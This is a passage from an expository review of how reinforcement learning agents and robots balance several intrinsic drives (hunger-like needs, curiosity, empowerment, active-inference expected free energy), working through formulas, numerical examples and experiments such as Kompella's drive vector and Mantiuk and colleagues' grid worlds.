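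The designer still has to choose the ends of the scale. If the motor had to shut down at 60°C, the heat drive would be at 0.67 and would come first. For a battery or a motor, the hardware is a guide to where the ends should be, but curiosity has no obvious equivalent of a full battery. White objected to treating exploration as a Hullian drive partly because no final act ends it. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, also calls it unclear whether all intrinsic motivations behave like needs in this respect.

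The survey gives a general form for the remaining steps. The level h of a need rises when the robot consumes the right resource and falls slightly with every other action:

h(next) = h + ψ after consuming the resource, and h − ε otherwise

Here ψ is the size of the benefit and ε is a small loss. With h* for the preferred level, the total drive is a weighted sum of the distances from the preferred levels:

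D = θ₁|h₁* − h₁| + θ₂|h₂* − h₂| + …, where θᵢ = f(hᵢ, ρᵢ)

Each weight θ is a nonlinear function f of the current level h and a separate priority ρ, whereas the weights in an ordinary weighted sum are fixed.

If each weight is the priority ρ times the distance from the preferred level, a drive adds ρ × distance² to the total. Suppose a robot is 0.4 short of energy and 0.5 short of water. If both priorities are 1, energy adds 0.16 and water adds 0.25, so water is more pressing. If the priority of energy is 2, energy adds 0.32 and the robot looks for a charger first, even though it is shorter of water. The same function makes recharging worth more when the battery is nearly empty. With a priority of 1, reducing the energy shortage from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the total by 0.17, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.03. These diminishing returns let an agent alternate between drives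 instead of settling on one. They also imply that a need can yield only a limited reward before it is satisfied, which later work proved.

The robot can estimate its priorities from experience. According to the survey, one way is to give higher priority to resources that are harder to obtain, so that the robot starts looking for them earlier. The balance between drives then depends on the environment, under a rule set by the designer. Later designs for purposeful robots also adjust their drives during operation.

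Konidaris and Barto demonstrated some benefits of their framework in an experiment. More specific evidence about adaptive priorities comes from *Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism*, which added them to a robot controller modelled on the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing actions. In a simple survival task, the robot adjusted its motivation to the density of resources and behaved more economically where it could, without reducing its chances of survival. Its earlier adaptation also strongly affected how it chose between a common resource and a rare one. Two robots with the same program and internal levels could therefore make different choices if their histories differed, which makes such robots harder to predict.

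A priority based on scarcity might also work badly for curiosity. As an agent learns its world, new information becomes harder to find, so the rule would keep raising the priority of curiosity where little is left to learn. An upper limit on the priority might prevent this, but a designer would have to choose another number.

The robot also has to learn how to act on its drives. It could include every drive level in the state, but with ten values for each of four levels, every location would have 10⁴ = 10,000 versions. The survey's alternative is to include only the dominant drive and learn separate action values for each drive. That needs only four versions of each location, but a robot looking for food then has no reason to stop for water on the way. Kompella and colleagues report that Konidaris and Barto's method learned about several goals and combined the results into one value function,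 using Sarsa(0), a standard method that updates an action's value after every step. They object that the drives change quickly and are not part of the state, so the same action in the same place can suddenly produce a different reward, and the method may never reach the best policy.

For some time, researchers had not settled how changes in internal levels affect reward. Food is more pleasant to a hungry animal than to a full one, but Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) wrote that researchers still lacked a unified view of the mechanisms that would help them reproduce this effect in artificial agents.

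### Turning towards whatever has been missing

Kompella and colleagues replaced separate levels with a single list of numbers, the *drive vector* D, which turns towards the kinds of stimulus the agent has recently received least. A stimulus here is anything that can satisfy a drive, such as food or rest. With two drives, D = (0.8, 0.6) means the pull towards food is 0.8 and the pull towards rest is 0.6. The vector always has length 1 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so when one pull falls, another rises.

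At each step the agent receives amounts ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on of the different stimuli. It divides each amount by a priority ρ between 0 and 1, which gives a list x with entries xᵢ = ξᵢ/ρᵢ. A higher priority makes the stimulus count for less, so the agent needs longer to be satisfied. The reward and the update are

r = D · x

D ← (1 − η)D − η(D · x)x, then rescale D to length 1

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and η is a small learning rate. The rule is called anti-Hebbian because it weakens connections between things that are active together, which Hebbian learning would strengthen. The better a stimulus matches the current drive vector, the more reward it gives and the more it pushes the vector away.

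Suppose D = (0.8, 0.6), η = 0.01, both priorities are 1 and the agent eats 6 units of food. The reward is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The update gives

(0.792 − 0.288, 0.594) = (0.504, 0.594)

and rescaling this to length 1 gives about (0.65, 0.76). The next 6 units of food will give a reward of only 3.9, while 6 units of rest, which would have given 3.6 before, will now give 4.6.

Kompella and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this makes the agent switch between drives. If the mix of incoming stimuli stays the same, D converges on the *minor component*, the direction in which the agent has received the least stimulation. They also showed that errors in the agent's estimated values stay within a limit while it pursues one drive. Their final theorem is that, after a finite number of steps, the agent's policy leaves the set of policies associated with one drive and enters a set associated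 with another. If there are only two drives, the agent therefore alternates between them. With three or more, the theorem as stated doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue every drive, and it doesn't limit how long the agent may pursue one before switching.

One condition is that the learning rate η times the largest average squared stimulus (strictly, the largest eigenvalue of the stimulus covariance matrix) must be less than 0.5. With η = 0.01, this limits a steady stimulus to about 7 units, since 0.01 × 7² = 0.49. A much larger stimulus could make the drive vector overshoot.

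Units still matter within that limit. In the example above, one step of eating multiplies the pull of food, relative to rest, by 0.63/0.99 ≈ 0.64. If the designer measured rest in units ten times as large, a step of rest would supply 0.6 instead of 6 and multiply the relative pull of rest by only about 0.996. About 124 steps of rest would then have the same effect as one step of eating, so the agent would spend nearly all its time resting. The drive with the smaller numbers tends to dominate here, unlike in a weighted sum, which tends to favor larger numbers. Giving rest a priority of 0.1 would correct the problem, but the designer would have to choose that value. In the experiments, all priorities were 1.

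The first experiment used a corridor of 50 positions, with food at position 10 and rest at position 40. Each source gave an average of 6 units per step, with random noise. The agent knew how its movements would change its position but had to learn where the sources were. It stayed at one source until its drive for that source had fallen far enough to make the other more valuable, then crossed the corridor. Over 20 runs, it collected more reward than an agent that wandered at random. This is a weak comparison because the random agent pursued no drive, and Kompella and colleagues did not test a fixed weighted sum.

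The agent plans as if its current drives would last forever. It recalculates its policy whenever the drive vector changes, but it doesn't anticipate that eating will make food less attractive or that it will become hungry on a long journey. The discount factor in the corridor was 0.95, so a reward 30 steps away counted for 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21 of its value. Rest therefore had to offer almost five times as much reward as food before the agent would cross the corridor for it. The agent still visits distant sources, but only after the imbalance between its drives has become large.

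In the second experiment, the agent moved through a three-room maze with 200 positions and a different stimulus in each room. After spending about 1,000 steps learning where things were, it began to switch regularly between the three stimuli, and over 20 runs it collected nearly equal amounts of each. This balance is better evidence than the total reward that no single drive dominated.

### Adding curiosity

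In their third experiment, Kompella and colleagues combined curiosity with hunger and rest. Besides food and a bed, the world contained a "book" and "music", each of which produced a pair of rapidly varying signals with a slow wave hidden in them. A separate learning program tried to extract the wave. The curiosity stimulus was a form of learning progress, the rate at which that program's error fell. Kompella and colleagues limited it to between 0 and 12 to make it comparable with food and rest.

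The agent learned both signals while it continued to eat and rest. As its progress on a signal slowed, it received less of the curiosity stimulus, so its curiosity drive stayed unsatisfied and it kept returning to the signal until it had learned it completely. With a fixed weight, the same decline would have reduced the influence of curiosity. When the error was close to zero, the system stored what it had learned, started a new learning program and reset the agent's expectations to optimistic values. The agent then explored again and found the second signal. In total, it received less stimulus for curiosity than for food or rest, which Kompella and colleagues attribute to the way curiosity fades.

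The world contained only two things to learn, and once the agent had learned both, nothing could satisfy its curiosity. The proof excludes any stimulus that is zero everywhere, and Kompella and colleagues note that such a stimulus can be removed from the drive vector. If the curiosity stimulus were left in, every meal and every rest would turn the vector further towards curiosity, and the rewards for food and rest would shrink towards zero. An agent in a larger world would need some way to distinguish a drive that nothing can satisfy any more from one it has neglected.

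Other robots have combined curiosity with bodily needs. Hsiao and Roy (2005), in *A Habit System for an Interactive Robot*, described a physical robot that alternated between conversation, self-preservation and curiosity. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) gave a robot called Reachy needs for food, drink and curiosity. Reachy is motivated to eat, drink or play depending on which need is furthest from its preferred level, and it makes a sound to tell a person which. Treating curiosity as a need makes it easy to compare with hunger. It also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is combining a recurring need like hunger with a one-time reward for learning something.

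Competence received much less attention. Breazeal's security drive resembled a competence drive, but the 1998 tests left out the learning it depended on, and Kompella and colleagues included no reward for mastering a skill. Their results show that an agent can alternate between two bodily needs and a fading curiosity drive in a small world, but not how it would divide its time between practising a skill and learning about the world.

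## Deriving several drives from one measure of information

Kompella and colleagues limited learning progress to between 0 and 12 to make it comparable with food and rest. They had to choose a range because the three drives had no common unit. Defining every drive as an amount of information might avoid such choices, since all the rewards would then be in bits and an agent could add them without rescaling. Curiosity and empowerment are natural candidates because the definitions of both already use entropy.

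### Two directions of flow

Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, treat the agent and its environment as two ends of a channel. Curiosity is a drive to increase the information that flows from the environment to the agent, and empowerment is a drive to increase the flow from the agent to the environment. If S and A are the current state and action, and S′ and A′ are the next ones, the rewards at each step are

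curiosity: I(S′; A′ | S, A)

empowerment: max I(A; S′ | S)

In both formulas, I stands for shared information, as in the original formula for empowerment, and anything after the vertical bar is already known. The curiosity reward is high when several states could come next and the agent's following action depends on which one does. The empowerment reward is the one-step version of the measure defined earlier. Both formulas build on work by Tiomkin and Tishby, who showed that the information flow over many steps is a sum of one-step terms, so an agent can collect it like any other reward.

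Two drives measured in the same unit can still differ in strength. An agent with four moves that reliably lead to different outcomes receives 2 bits of empowerment reward at every step, while a discovery worth 2 bits is rewarded only once, so empowerment can dominate the total reward over time.

The designer also has to decide how many steps ahead to measure empowerment. Magrans de Abril and Kanai count information about the whole path. On an open grid, two moves can trace 16 paths, which gives 4 bits, and ten moves give 20 bits. The older definition counts only the final position. Two moves can end in nine places, which gives 3.2 bits. These choices change how much empowerment weighs relative to curiosity, even though all the figures are in bits.

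### Replacing bits with prediction errors

These quantities are hard to compute when positions and movements are continuous, so Magrans de Abril and Kanai replaced the entropies with prediction errors. One neural network, f, predicts the next state from the current state and action. Another, k, also receives the action that the agent will take after that. The curiosity reward becomes

r = ‖s′ − ŝ_f‖ − α‖s′ − ŝ_k‖

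where ŝ_f and ŝ_k are the two predictions and s′ is the actual next state. With α = 1, the reward is the amount by which the extra action improves the prediction, which matches the original formula. With α = 0, it is the ordinary prediction-error reward.

Magrans de Abril and Kanai call the second term "homeostatic" because it draws the agent towards situations it already knows. It isn't a need in the sense used here, since it has no internal variable with a preferred level. The coefficient α works much like the weight in a weighted sum. Suppose that in one place the errors of f and k are 3 and 1, and in a familiar place both are 0.1. The rewards are then:

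| α | Unfamiliar place | Familiar place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | −4 | −0.6 |

The agent prefers the unfamiliar place until α passes about 3.2, and the familiar one after that. What is nominally a single drive therefore contains a weight.

The rewards are also now distances rather than bits, and they do not estimate the original quantity very well. In the experiment described below, the world was deterministic, so the current position and action determined the next position. If the probabilities in the formula are those of the world itself, the exact curiosity reward was zero everywhere. The prediction errors instead measured how much the networks still had to learn.

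Magrans de Abril and Kanai changed the empowerment reward in a similar way. It became the spread of the next states that f predicts for random actions, minus the error of f's prediction for the action the agent takes. This removes the search for the best action probabilities and treats all actions as equally likely, which they acknowledge could matter in nondeterministic worlds.

### The three-room experiment

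The agent lived in a simulated space of 40 by 40 units, divided into three rooms connected by doors. It could sense its exact position and move up to 10 units in each direction. If it hit a wall, it returned to where it had been. Each episode started at a random position and lasted ten steps. Half of the agent's actions were random. Magrans de Abril and Kanai trained agents with each whole-number value of α from 0 to 7, for 150,000 episodes and three runs each. They then tested the accuracy of f on ten million randomly generated samples.

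Raising α improved the model, and the lowest mean squared error was 0.87, at α = 7. With this value, the agent tended to stay near the doors, where movement is hardest to predict. But an agent that only moved at random had a lower error of 0.67. Magrans de Abril and Kanai consider this comparison unfair because the random starting positions let the random agent sample every part of the rooms. When they raised the share of random actions to 90% and kept α at 7, the error fell to 0.55. They give no result for α = 0 with 90% random actions, so it is unclear how much the homeostatic term contributed to the improvement.

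A second test gives better evidence that curiosity helps. Every episode started in the bottom room, and the agent had to pass through two doors to reach the top room. The random agent got there an average of 145 times in 150,000 episodes, about once in a thousand. Agents with the curiosity reward got there far more often at every value of α.

To test empowerment, Magrans de Abril and Kanai used the network f, which a curious agent had trained, to compute an empowerment reward for a second agent. The second agent learned to stand near the doors, where it had the most options. This shows that training with one drive can produce the world model that another requires. But each agent received only one of the two rewards, so the experiment did not balance the drives and could not have shown whether one would dominate the other. Both drives also favoured the doors, so even an agent with both might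 have faced little conflict in these rooms.

Magrans de Abril and Kanai left the balance between the two rewards to future work, proposing a controller that would adjust their contributions during learning, along with α and the share of random actions. They therefore expected a combined agent to need weights even though both drives came from the same measure. Others have tested a combined agent in a grid world.

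### Preferences and information in one sum

Active inference makes a stronger claim about a common unit. It is a theory of perception and action, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an agent chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, write this quantity as

G(a) = −E[ln p\*(o)] − I(s; o | a)

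Here o is what the agent will observe after action a, s is the hidden state of the world, and E is the average over the observations the agent expects. The distribution p\* represents the agent's preferences by giving the observations it most wants the highest probability. The first term is small when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second is the expected information gain about the hidden state, which lowers G. A need can be represented as a distribution that peaks at the preferred level, such as a full battery.

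Both terms use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). According to Sweeney and colleagues, this shared scale lets the agent combine the two in one objective. *Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes*, a paper that applies active inference to human choices, goes further and says that minimising expected free energy "dissolves the exploration-exploitation trade-off".

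For example, suppose a robot can go to a charger that always works or to an untried one that it estimates has a 50% chance of working. Its preferences are 0.7 for ending up charged and 0.3 for ending up uncharged.

- The known charger has a preference term of −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and provides no information, so G = 0.357.
- The untried charger has a preference term of ½(−ln 0.7) + ½(−ln 0.3) = 0.780. Trying it settles a question with two equally likely answers, which is worth ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so G = 0.780 − 0.693 = 0.087.

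The robot tries the new charger because that option has the lower G. If the programmer worked in bits, every number would be 1.44 times larger, but the choice would be the same. A common unit therefore prevents a change of units from deciding which drive wins, as it could when one drive was measured in centimetres and another in bits.

### The weight inside the preferences

The programmer still had to choose 0.7 and 0.3. A programmer who thought that charging mattered more could sharpen the preferences by raising each probability to a power λ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With λ = 2, the squares are 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.845 and 0.155.

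| Sharpness λ | Preference for charged | G, known charger | G, untried charger | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.000 | Untried |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.087 | Untried |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.169 | 0.323 | Known |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 1.035 | Known |

Doubling the sharpness reverses the robot's choice, although the robot still prefers the same outcome, has the same beliefs and uses the same unit. The choice switches when the preference for being charged reaches 0.8.

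The reason is simple algebra. The logarithm of the sharpened preference is λ ln p\*(o) minus a constant that is the same for every action. The agent therefore chooses the action with the highest value of

λ E[ln p\*(o)] + I(s; o | a)

and dividing by λ leaves the ranking unchanged:

E[ln p\*(o)] + (1/λ) I(s; o | a)

This is a weighted sum in which information gain has a weight of 1/λ. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, derives the same weight and warns that if λ is too low, information may distract the agent from its task. At the other extreme, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) includes a proof that, as preferences become infinitely sharp, minimising expected free energy one step ahead maximises reward. Either term can therefore dominate, depending on how sharp the designer makes the preferences.

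Sweeney and colleagues' own formulas include another weight. When an agent has habits, its objective includes a penalty for departing from them. The penalty is also in nats, but the formula multiplies it by 1/γ, where γ is a separate parameter. Sweeney and colleagues describe γ as an "exchange rate" between utility and the cost of processing information.

### Choosing the weight openly

Some researchers who use active inference make the weight explicit. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, start from expected free energy and arrive at a rule that maximises

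β × (information gain) − (expected cost)

where β is the temperature of the preferences, the inverse of their sharpness. They call it the degree of curiosity and tested it on simulated monitoring tasks in which an agent chose where to take measurements. The best fixed β was 0.1 when the agent had to locate a source well enough to send a response team. It was 0 when mistakes in some places were more costly than in others, and 5 when the agent had to decide which suspected sources to repair. At β = 0 the agent still took useful measurements, because in these tasks the other term rewarded measurements that would improve the final decision. The best weight thus depended heavily on the task, even though the information term was in the same unit throughout.

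The same group proved a lower limit for β in *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026). Under certain conditions, the agent's beliefs converge on the truth and its total loss stays within a bound, provided that

β ≥ min (expected cost / information gain)

β must be at least the lowest expected cost per nat of information among the available actions. If the best measurement has an expected cost of 0.5 and provides 0.25 nats, β must be at least 2. Below this limit, the agent may keep choosing low-cost actions that teach it nothing. If β is too high, the agent explores more than it needs to, which increased losses in the group's experiments.

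The minimum β rises as the drive fades. If the same measurement later provides only 0.025 nats, β must be at least 20. Li and colleagues therefore suggest raising β when the expected information gain is small, but for optimisation they suggest starting with a high β and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. These suggestions can conflict late in learning, when the agent is confident and little information is left. Li and colleagues describe the best way to adapt β as an open problem.

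*Pragmatic Curiosity* offers a practical schedule for setting the weight β. At each step, the agent calculates the ratio of expected cost to information gain for each informative option, takes a chosen percentile of these ratios, and multiplies it by a factor that falls as the agent's uncertainty falls. For example, if the percentile ratio is 4, half of the original uncertainty remains and the scaling constant is 1, β is 2. Of the schedule settings that Li and colleagues tried, 44% came within 5% of the best result for the task, compared with 20% of the fixed weights. The schedule was therefore less sensitive to tuning, but a high fixed β still did best at choosing which sources to repair. Someone also has to choose the schedule's percentile, scaling constant, and upper and lower limits.

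### Information about what?

Another choice is what the information should be about. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) separates information about the current hidden state from information about the parameters of the agent's model. For example, a tea drinker might wonder whether there is milk in this cup, which is a question about the state, or what milky tea tastes like, which is a question about the model.

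They compared the two in a simulated maze where a rat chose between a small, certain reward and a larger, uncertain one. When the larger reward came 85% of the time, an agent that sought information about its model soon learned to choose it. An agent that sought information about the hidden state always took the certain reward, because it avoided observations that were ambiguous about the state. In another version, the chance of the larger reward changed at random on every trial, and the agent could check a cue before choosing. The agent that sought information about the state did best in this version, because learning the odds on one trial didn't help on the next.

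Both kinds of information gain are measured in nats, but they can lead an agent to act in opposite ways. Their shared unit does not determine their relative weights, so adding them equally is the designer's choice. Li and colleagues likewise treat the choice of what to learn about as separate from the choice of β.

### How active-inference researchers reply

Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that there is a weighting, which they call "implicit". In their account, the weighting depends on how precise the agent's preferences are and how uncertain the agent is about the world. An agent that strongly prefers one outcome will mostly pursue it, and an agent facing a very uncertain option will mostly investigate that option. The balance therefore follows from the agent's preferences and beliefs, and the designer does not add it separately.

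This reply is partly convincing because the balance shifts during learning without a schedule. In one simulation, the uncertain arm of the maze gave a reward half the time. The agent explored it for about ten trials, then switched to the certain reward once it was confident of the odds. However, preferences in these simulations stay fixed while uncertainty shrinks, so they eventually control nearly all behaviour, as happens when a drive with a fixed weight fades.

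The reply is also more convincing for animals than for robots. Sweeney and colleagues describe preferred outcomes as those characteristic of a particular kind of system. An animal's normal body temperature, for example, would give researchers some basis for estimating how sharp its preference is. Schwartenbeck and colleagues had to choose the numbers for their simulated rat. They gave the large reward a score of 4 and the starting position 0, which made the reward e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable in the rat's preferences. Halving the scores would have reduced this ratio to e² ≈ 7.4 and doubled the weight of information relative to preferences.

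People also seem to differ in this weight. *Active inference and the two-step task* fits an active-inference model to people's choices in a standard decision experiment. About half of the participants gave information gain enough weight for their behaviour to differ from pure reward-seeking. In other experiments, monkeys wanted advance information about a water reward more when the reward was larger. This is a further difficulty for a simple sum, which predicts that the information should be equally attractive whatever the size of the reward. Schwartenbeck and colleagues could reproduce the monkeys' preference only by also assuming that larger rewards make choices less random.

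*Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) presents preferences as constraints on information-seeking, so that an agent explores only where it also expects good outcomes. In the formula, however, preferences rule out an outcome only if they assign it zero probability, because ln 0 is minus infinity. If a robot's preferences assigned a flat battery a probability of 0.01, the penalty for one would be −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats, and the robot would still risk it for enough information.

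Wei offers a different justification, based on the value of information for later decisions. A perfect planner needs no separate curiosity reward, because it already accounts for the reward that learning now may bring later. Wei's agents plan as if they will learn nothing from future observations, and the information term partly makes up for this. Wei proves a smaller upper bound on the resulting loss with the term than without it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the preferences are strong enough for reward to outweigh information.

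The value of information to a perfect planner also depends on how the agent will use it. Finding out whether the untried charger works is worth a lot to a robot that will pass it every day and nothing to one that will never return, although the information gain is 0.693 nats in both cases. Information has no value to a perfect planner that has no preferences between outcomes. Wei's argument therefore supports curiosity as a means to other goals, but does not establish how much an agent should value learning for its own sake.

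## Adding information gain to empowerment in a grid world

Magrans de Abril and Kanai gave curiosity and empowerment to separate agents. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) gave one agent both rewards and compared it with agents that had only one of them. As far as they knew, nobody had combined empowerment and a curiosity reward in this way. *Towards empowerment gain through causal structure learning in model-based reinforcement learning* presents a related method that uses the drives at different stages. Empowerment guides exploration, and a curiosity reward is added later, while the agent learns a task.

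Mantiuk and colleagues chose information gain as the curiosity reward because it improves the agent's predictions of what its actions will do, and the agent needs those predictions to compute empowerment. They also chose it because it led to more thorough exploration than novelty in their tests.

### The world and the table-based agent

The world is a grid of floor, walls, lava and ice. Lava kills the agent and ends the episode. On ice the agent slips and cannot control where it ends up. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. It starts in a room in the upper right corner and has to leave through a narrow gap between walls and lava. It can reach a larger area in the bottom right by a short cut across the ice or by a longer route over solid floor.

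The simpler of the two agents always observes its position and the direction it is facing, which together make up its state. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the counts to make predictions. At first, it treats every state as an equally likely result of any action. A single observation then outweighs these initial predictions by 100 to 1, so after one try the agent assigns a probability of about 99% to the action having the same result next time.

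### What each drive does alone

Mantiuk and colleagues ran this agent for 10,000 steps with each reward and repeated each run five times. With information gain alone, it discovered more of the world than with any other reward, but it often slipped from the ice into the lava and died.

Their formula helps explain why the ice was so attractive. The reward is how much the agent expects one more try to change its predictions. In a world of 300 states, an untried action earns a reward of about 8.1 bits. After four tries, an action on solid floor earns about 0.007 bits. If four tries on ice ended in four different places, the next one earns about 0.08 bits, more than ten times as much. An agent that has learned the floor therefore goes back to the ice. Mantiuk and colleagues write that information gain does not account for the fact that experience cannot reduce this randomness. By their formula,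 the reward on ice still shrinks, but more slowly than the reward on floor.

With empowerment alone, the agent stayed in its starting state and never died. Mantiuk and colleagues measured empowerment one step ahead. On solid floor, the agent's three actions lead to three different states, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. This holds even when the agent faces a wall, provided that bumping into the wall leaves it where it was, because turning left or right still changes its direction. The agent therefore has as much control in the corner where it starts as in the middle of a room. In a state where it has tried nothing, the agent makes the same prediction for all three actions and so estimates its empowerment as zero. Leaving the corner for such a state appears to reduce its control and bring no benefit.

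### Why the sum favours unfamiliar floor

Mantiuk and colleagues illustrate the two rewards with four cells, two on floor and two on ice. The numbers below are simplified by assuming that information gain is 1 bit in a cell the agent is still learning about and 0 in one it has learned, and that actions on ice don't affect where the agent goes.

| Cell | Information gain | Empowerment | Sum | Product |
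|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar floor | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar floor | 1 | 1.58 | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| Familiar ice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar ice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Information gain is the same for unfamiliar floor and unfamiliar ice, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid the ice. The agent also needs a reason to explore, which empowerment doesn't provide because it is the same for familiar and unfamiliar floor. The sum of the two is highest for unfamiliar floor. It is also higher for familiar floor than for unfamiliar ice, so the agent prefers floor it already knows to ice it could learn about but can't control.

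That second preference holds only while the ice offers less than 1.58 bits of information. An untried action offers about 8, so the agent will try the ice at first. One slip won't deter it, because after a single try it is 99% sure that the same action will take it to the same place. Its estimate of empowerment falls only after several slips. Empowerment can therefore restrain curiosity about a danger the agent has already learned it cannot control, but it offers little protection the first time.

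The product of information gain and empowerment, by contrast, is zero on familiar floor, so the agent has no incentive to stay there. It is also zero on ice once the agent knows that its actions make no difference there. But it is zero in any state where the agent has not yet tried an action, because estimated empowerment there is zero.

### What the combined agent did

With the sum of empowerment and information gain, the table-based agent explored most of the world and, according to Mantiuk and colleagues, avoided uncontrollable places as soon as it recognised them. It discovered more states per death than with information gain alone. The paper gives these ratios only in a chart, without exact values, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

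The ratio can also mislead on its own. An agent that finds 200 states and dies 40 times has a ratio of 5, while one that finds 20 states and dies twice has a ratio of 10. The ratio is undefined for the agent with empowerment alone, which never died. Mantiuk and colleagues therefore also plot discoveries and deaths separately, which makes the experiment a reasonable test of whether one drive dominates the other. The combined agent neither stayed in its corner, as it would have if empowerment had dominated, nor died about as often as the agent with information gain alone, as it would have if information gain had dominated.

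The test is less informative about the end of a run. Information gain shrinks as the agent learns, while empowerment stays at 1.58 bits for every step on solid floor, so empowerment probably makes up nearly all of the reward by then. Measuring discoveries and deaths would not show this, because an agent that has explored the world has little left to discover, and empowerment keeps it off the ice.

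This world also makes the drives fairly easy to combine, because the agent doesn't have to give up its steady reward to explore. It collects the same 1.58 bits on every familiar stretch of floor, including those it crosses on the way somewhere new. If it had to choose, the steady reward could easily outweigh a discovery that is rewarded only once.

### The Dreamer agent

The second agent used DreamerV3 and learned from images of the part of the grid it could see. It built an internal description of each state, which Mantiuk and colleagues used to compute the rewards. They ran the agent for a million steps in the same world.

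With empowerment alone, this agent explored all of its starting room but never got through the gap, which agents with the other rewards did. Combining information gain and empowerment again had some advantage, but less than for the table-based agent.

One likely reason is that the information-gain reward differed from the table-based agent's. It depended on the difference between the state the agent predicted and the state it inferred after seeing the new image. A wall that moves at random would therefore keep producing reward, like the noisy television, even if the agent's model were perfect. The table-based agent was rewarded for gaining information about the rules of the world, so its reward ran out once it had learned them.

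The empowerment reward was also cruder, because it was calculated as if the agent chose its actions at random, without a search for the best action probabilities. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards with DreamerV3 and two variants of it. Curiosity rewards did best overall, though no single reward was best everywhere, and competence rewards did much worse when the agent learned from images. Keller and colleagues suspect that the usual methods of estimating shared information work poorly on images. Mantiuk and colleagues used a different method, so that problem may not explain their result.

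### Four more worlds

Mantiuk and colleagues then separated danger from randomness by building four kinds of world. Some were harmless, while others contained lava or balls that reduced the agent's reward. Some were predictable, while in others walls or balls moved at random. Mantiuk and colleagues first trained the Dreamer agent in each kind of world with only its intrinsic reward, then tested it in new worlds of the same kind with only an extrinsic reward.

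In general, novelty and information gain did better in the predictable worlds and empowerment did better in the random ones. Mantiuk and colleagues report that the sum and the product were generally as good as or better than either drive alone. The differences were mostly small. In three of the four kinds of world, all but one of the scores were between 0.79 and 0.88, and the other was 0.70. In the fourth, every agent lost more than it gained, scoring between −0.39 and −0.22. These results are fairly weak evidence that combining the drives helps an agent with later tasks.

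The agents' behaviour during the first phase differed much more. Mantiuk and colleagues looked closely at the random but harmless worlds, where information gain worked least well. They measured how varied each agent's observations were and how much reward it would have earned by reaching a goal, though the agents did not learn from this reward. They report the goal reward as an average per step, which the table converts to a total per million steps.

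| Intrinsic reward | Goal reward per million steps | Variety of observations (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.5 | 0.41 |
| Information gain | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| Empowerment | 25.3 | 0.49 |
| Sum | 6.4 | 0.75 |
| Product | 4.6 | 0.76 |

The agent with information gain stayed near its starting point and watched the walls move. Empowerment made the agent roam, the opposite of its effect in the first world. In predictable worlds, the agent settled in open areas away from obstacles, which Mantiuk and colleagues call its "comfort zone", but when objects moved at random, standing still no longer kept its options open.

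Agents that combined information gain and empowerment earned about six times the goal reward of agents with information gain alone, but only about a quarter of what agents with empowerment alone earned. Adding empowerment therefore reduced the agent's attraction to random events without removing it. The combined agents had the most varied observations, which suggests that both drives still influenced what they did.

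### Equal weights and nothing else

Mantiuk and colleagues combined the drives only as a plain sum and a plain product. They did not vary the weights, so their results do not show how much the benefit depends on weighting the drives equally.

A rough calculation for the table-based agent suggests that the range of workable weights is wide but limited. If a designer multiplies empowerment by 6 in a world of 300 states, the agent receives a reward of about 9.5 per step on familiar floor, more than the 8.1 for an untried action, so it has little reason to leave its corner. With a multiplier of 0.01, the reward on familiar floor is only about 0.02, less than the 0.08 for ice after four tries, so the agent keeps going back to the ice. Equal weights fall between these extremes.

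The upper limit also depends on the size of the world, even though both drives are measured in bits. The reward for an untried action is close to the logarithm of the number of states, so in a world of 30 states it would be a little under 5 bits instead of 8.1. A smaller weight on empowerment would then be enough to keep the agent at home.

Mantiuk and colleagues propose that future agents should adjust the weights to the type of environment. Their results support this idea, since empowerment kept the agent in one place in predictable worlds and made it roam in random ones. They also acknowledge that grid worlds leave out the difficulties of open-ended environments.

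### Research in 2026

Zhou and Wu later joined other colleagues in comparing the drives. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026), they asked 70 people to work out how a set of flasks affected one another. At each step, participants chose how finely to measure the results and which property of which flask to change. Ordinary empowerment best predicted what they changed. A new version, which measures control over one's own model of the world, best predicted how finely they measured, ahead of information gain. The pair of rewards that best predicted both choices together was the two kinds of empowerment, with no curiosity reward.

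Other work suggests that the empowerment-driven agent was timid partly because it looked only one step ahead. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026), a research agenda, gives an example in which an agent presses a button twice, choosing between two buttons each time, and a light then shows whether the two choices differed. Neither press has a visible effect on its own, so one-step empowerment is zero, but two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

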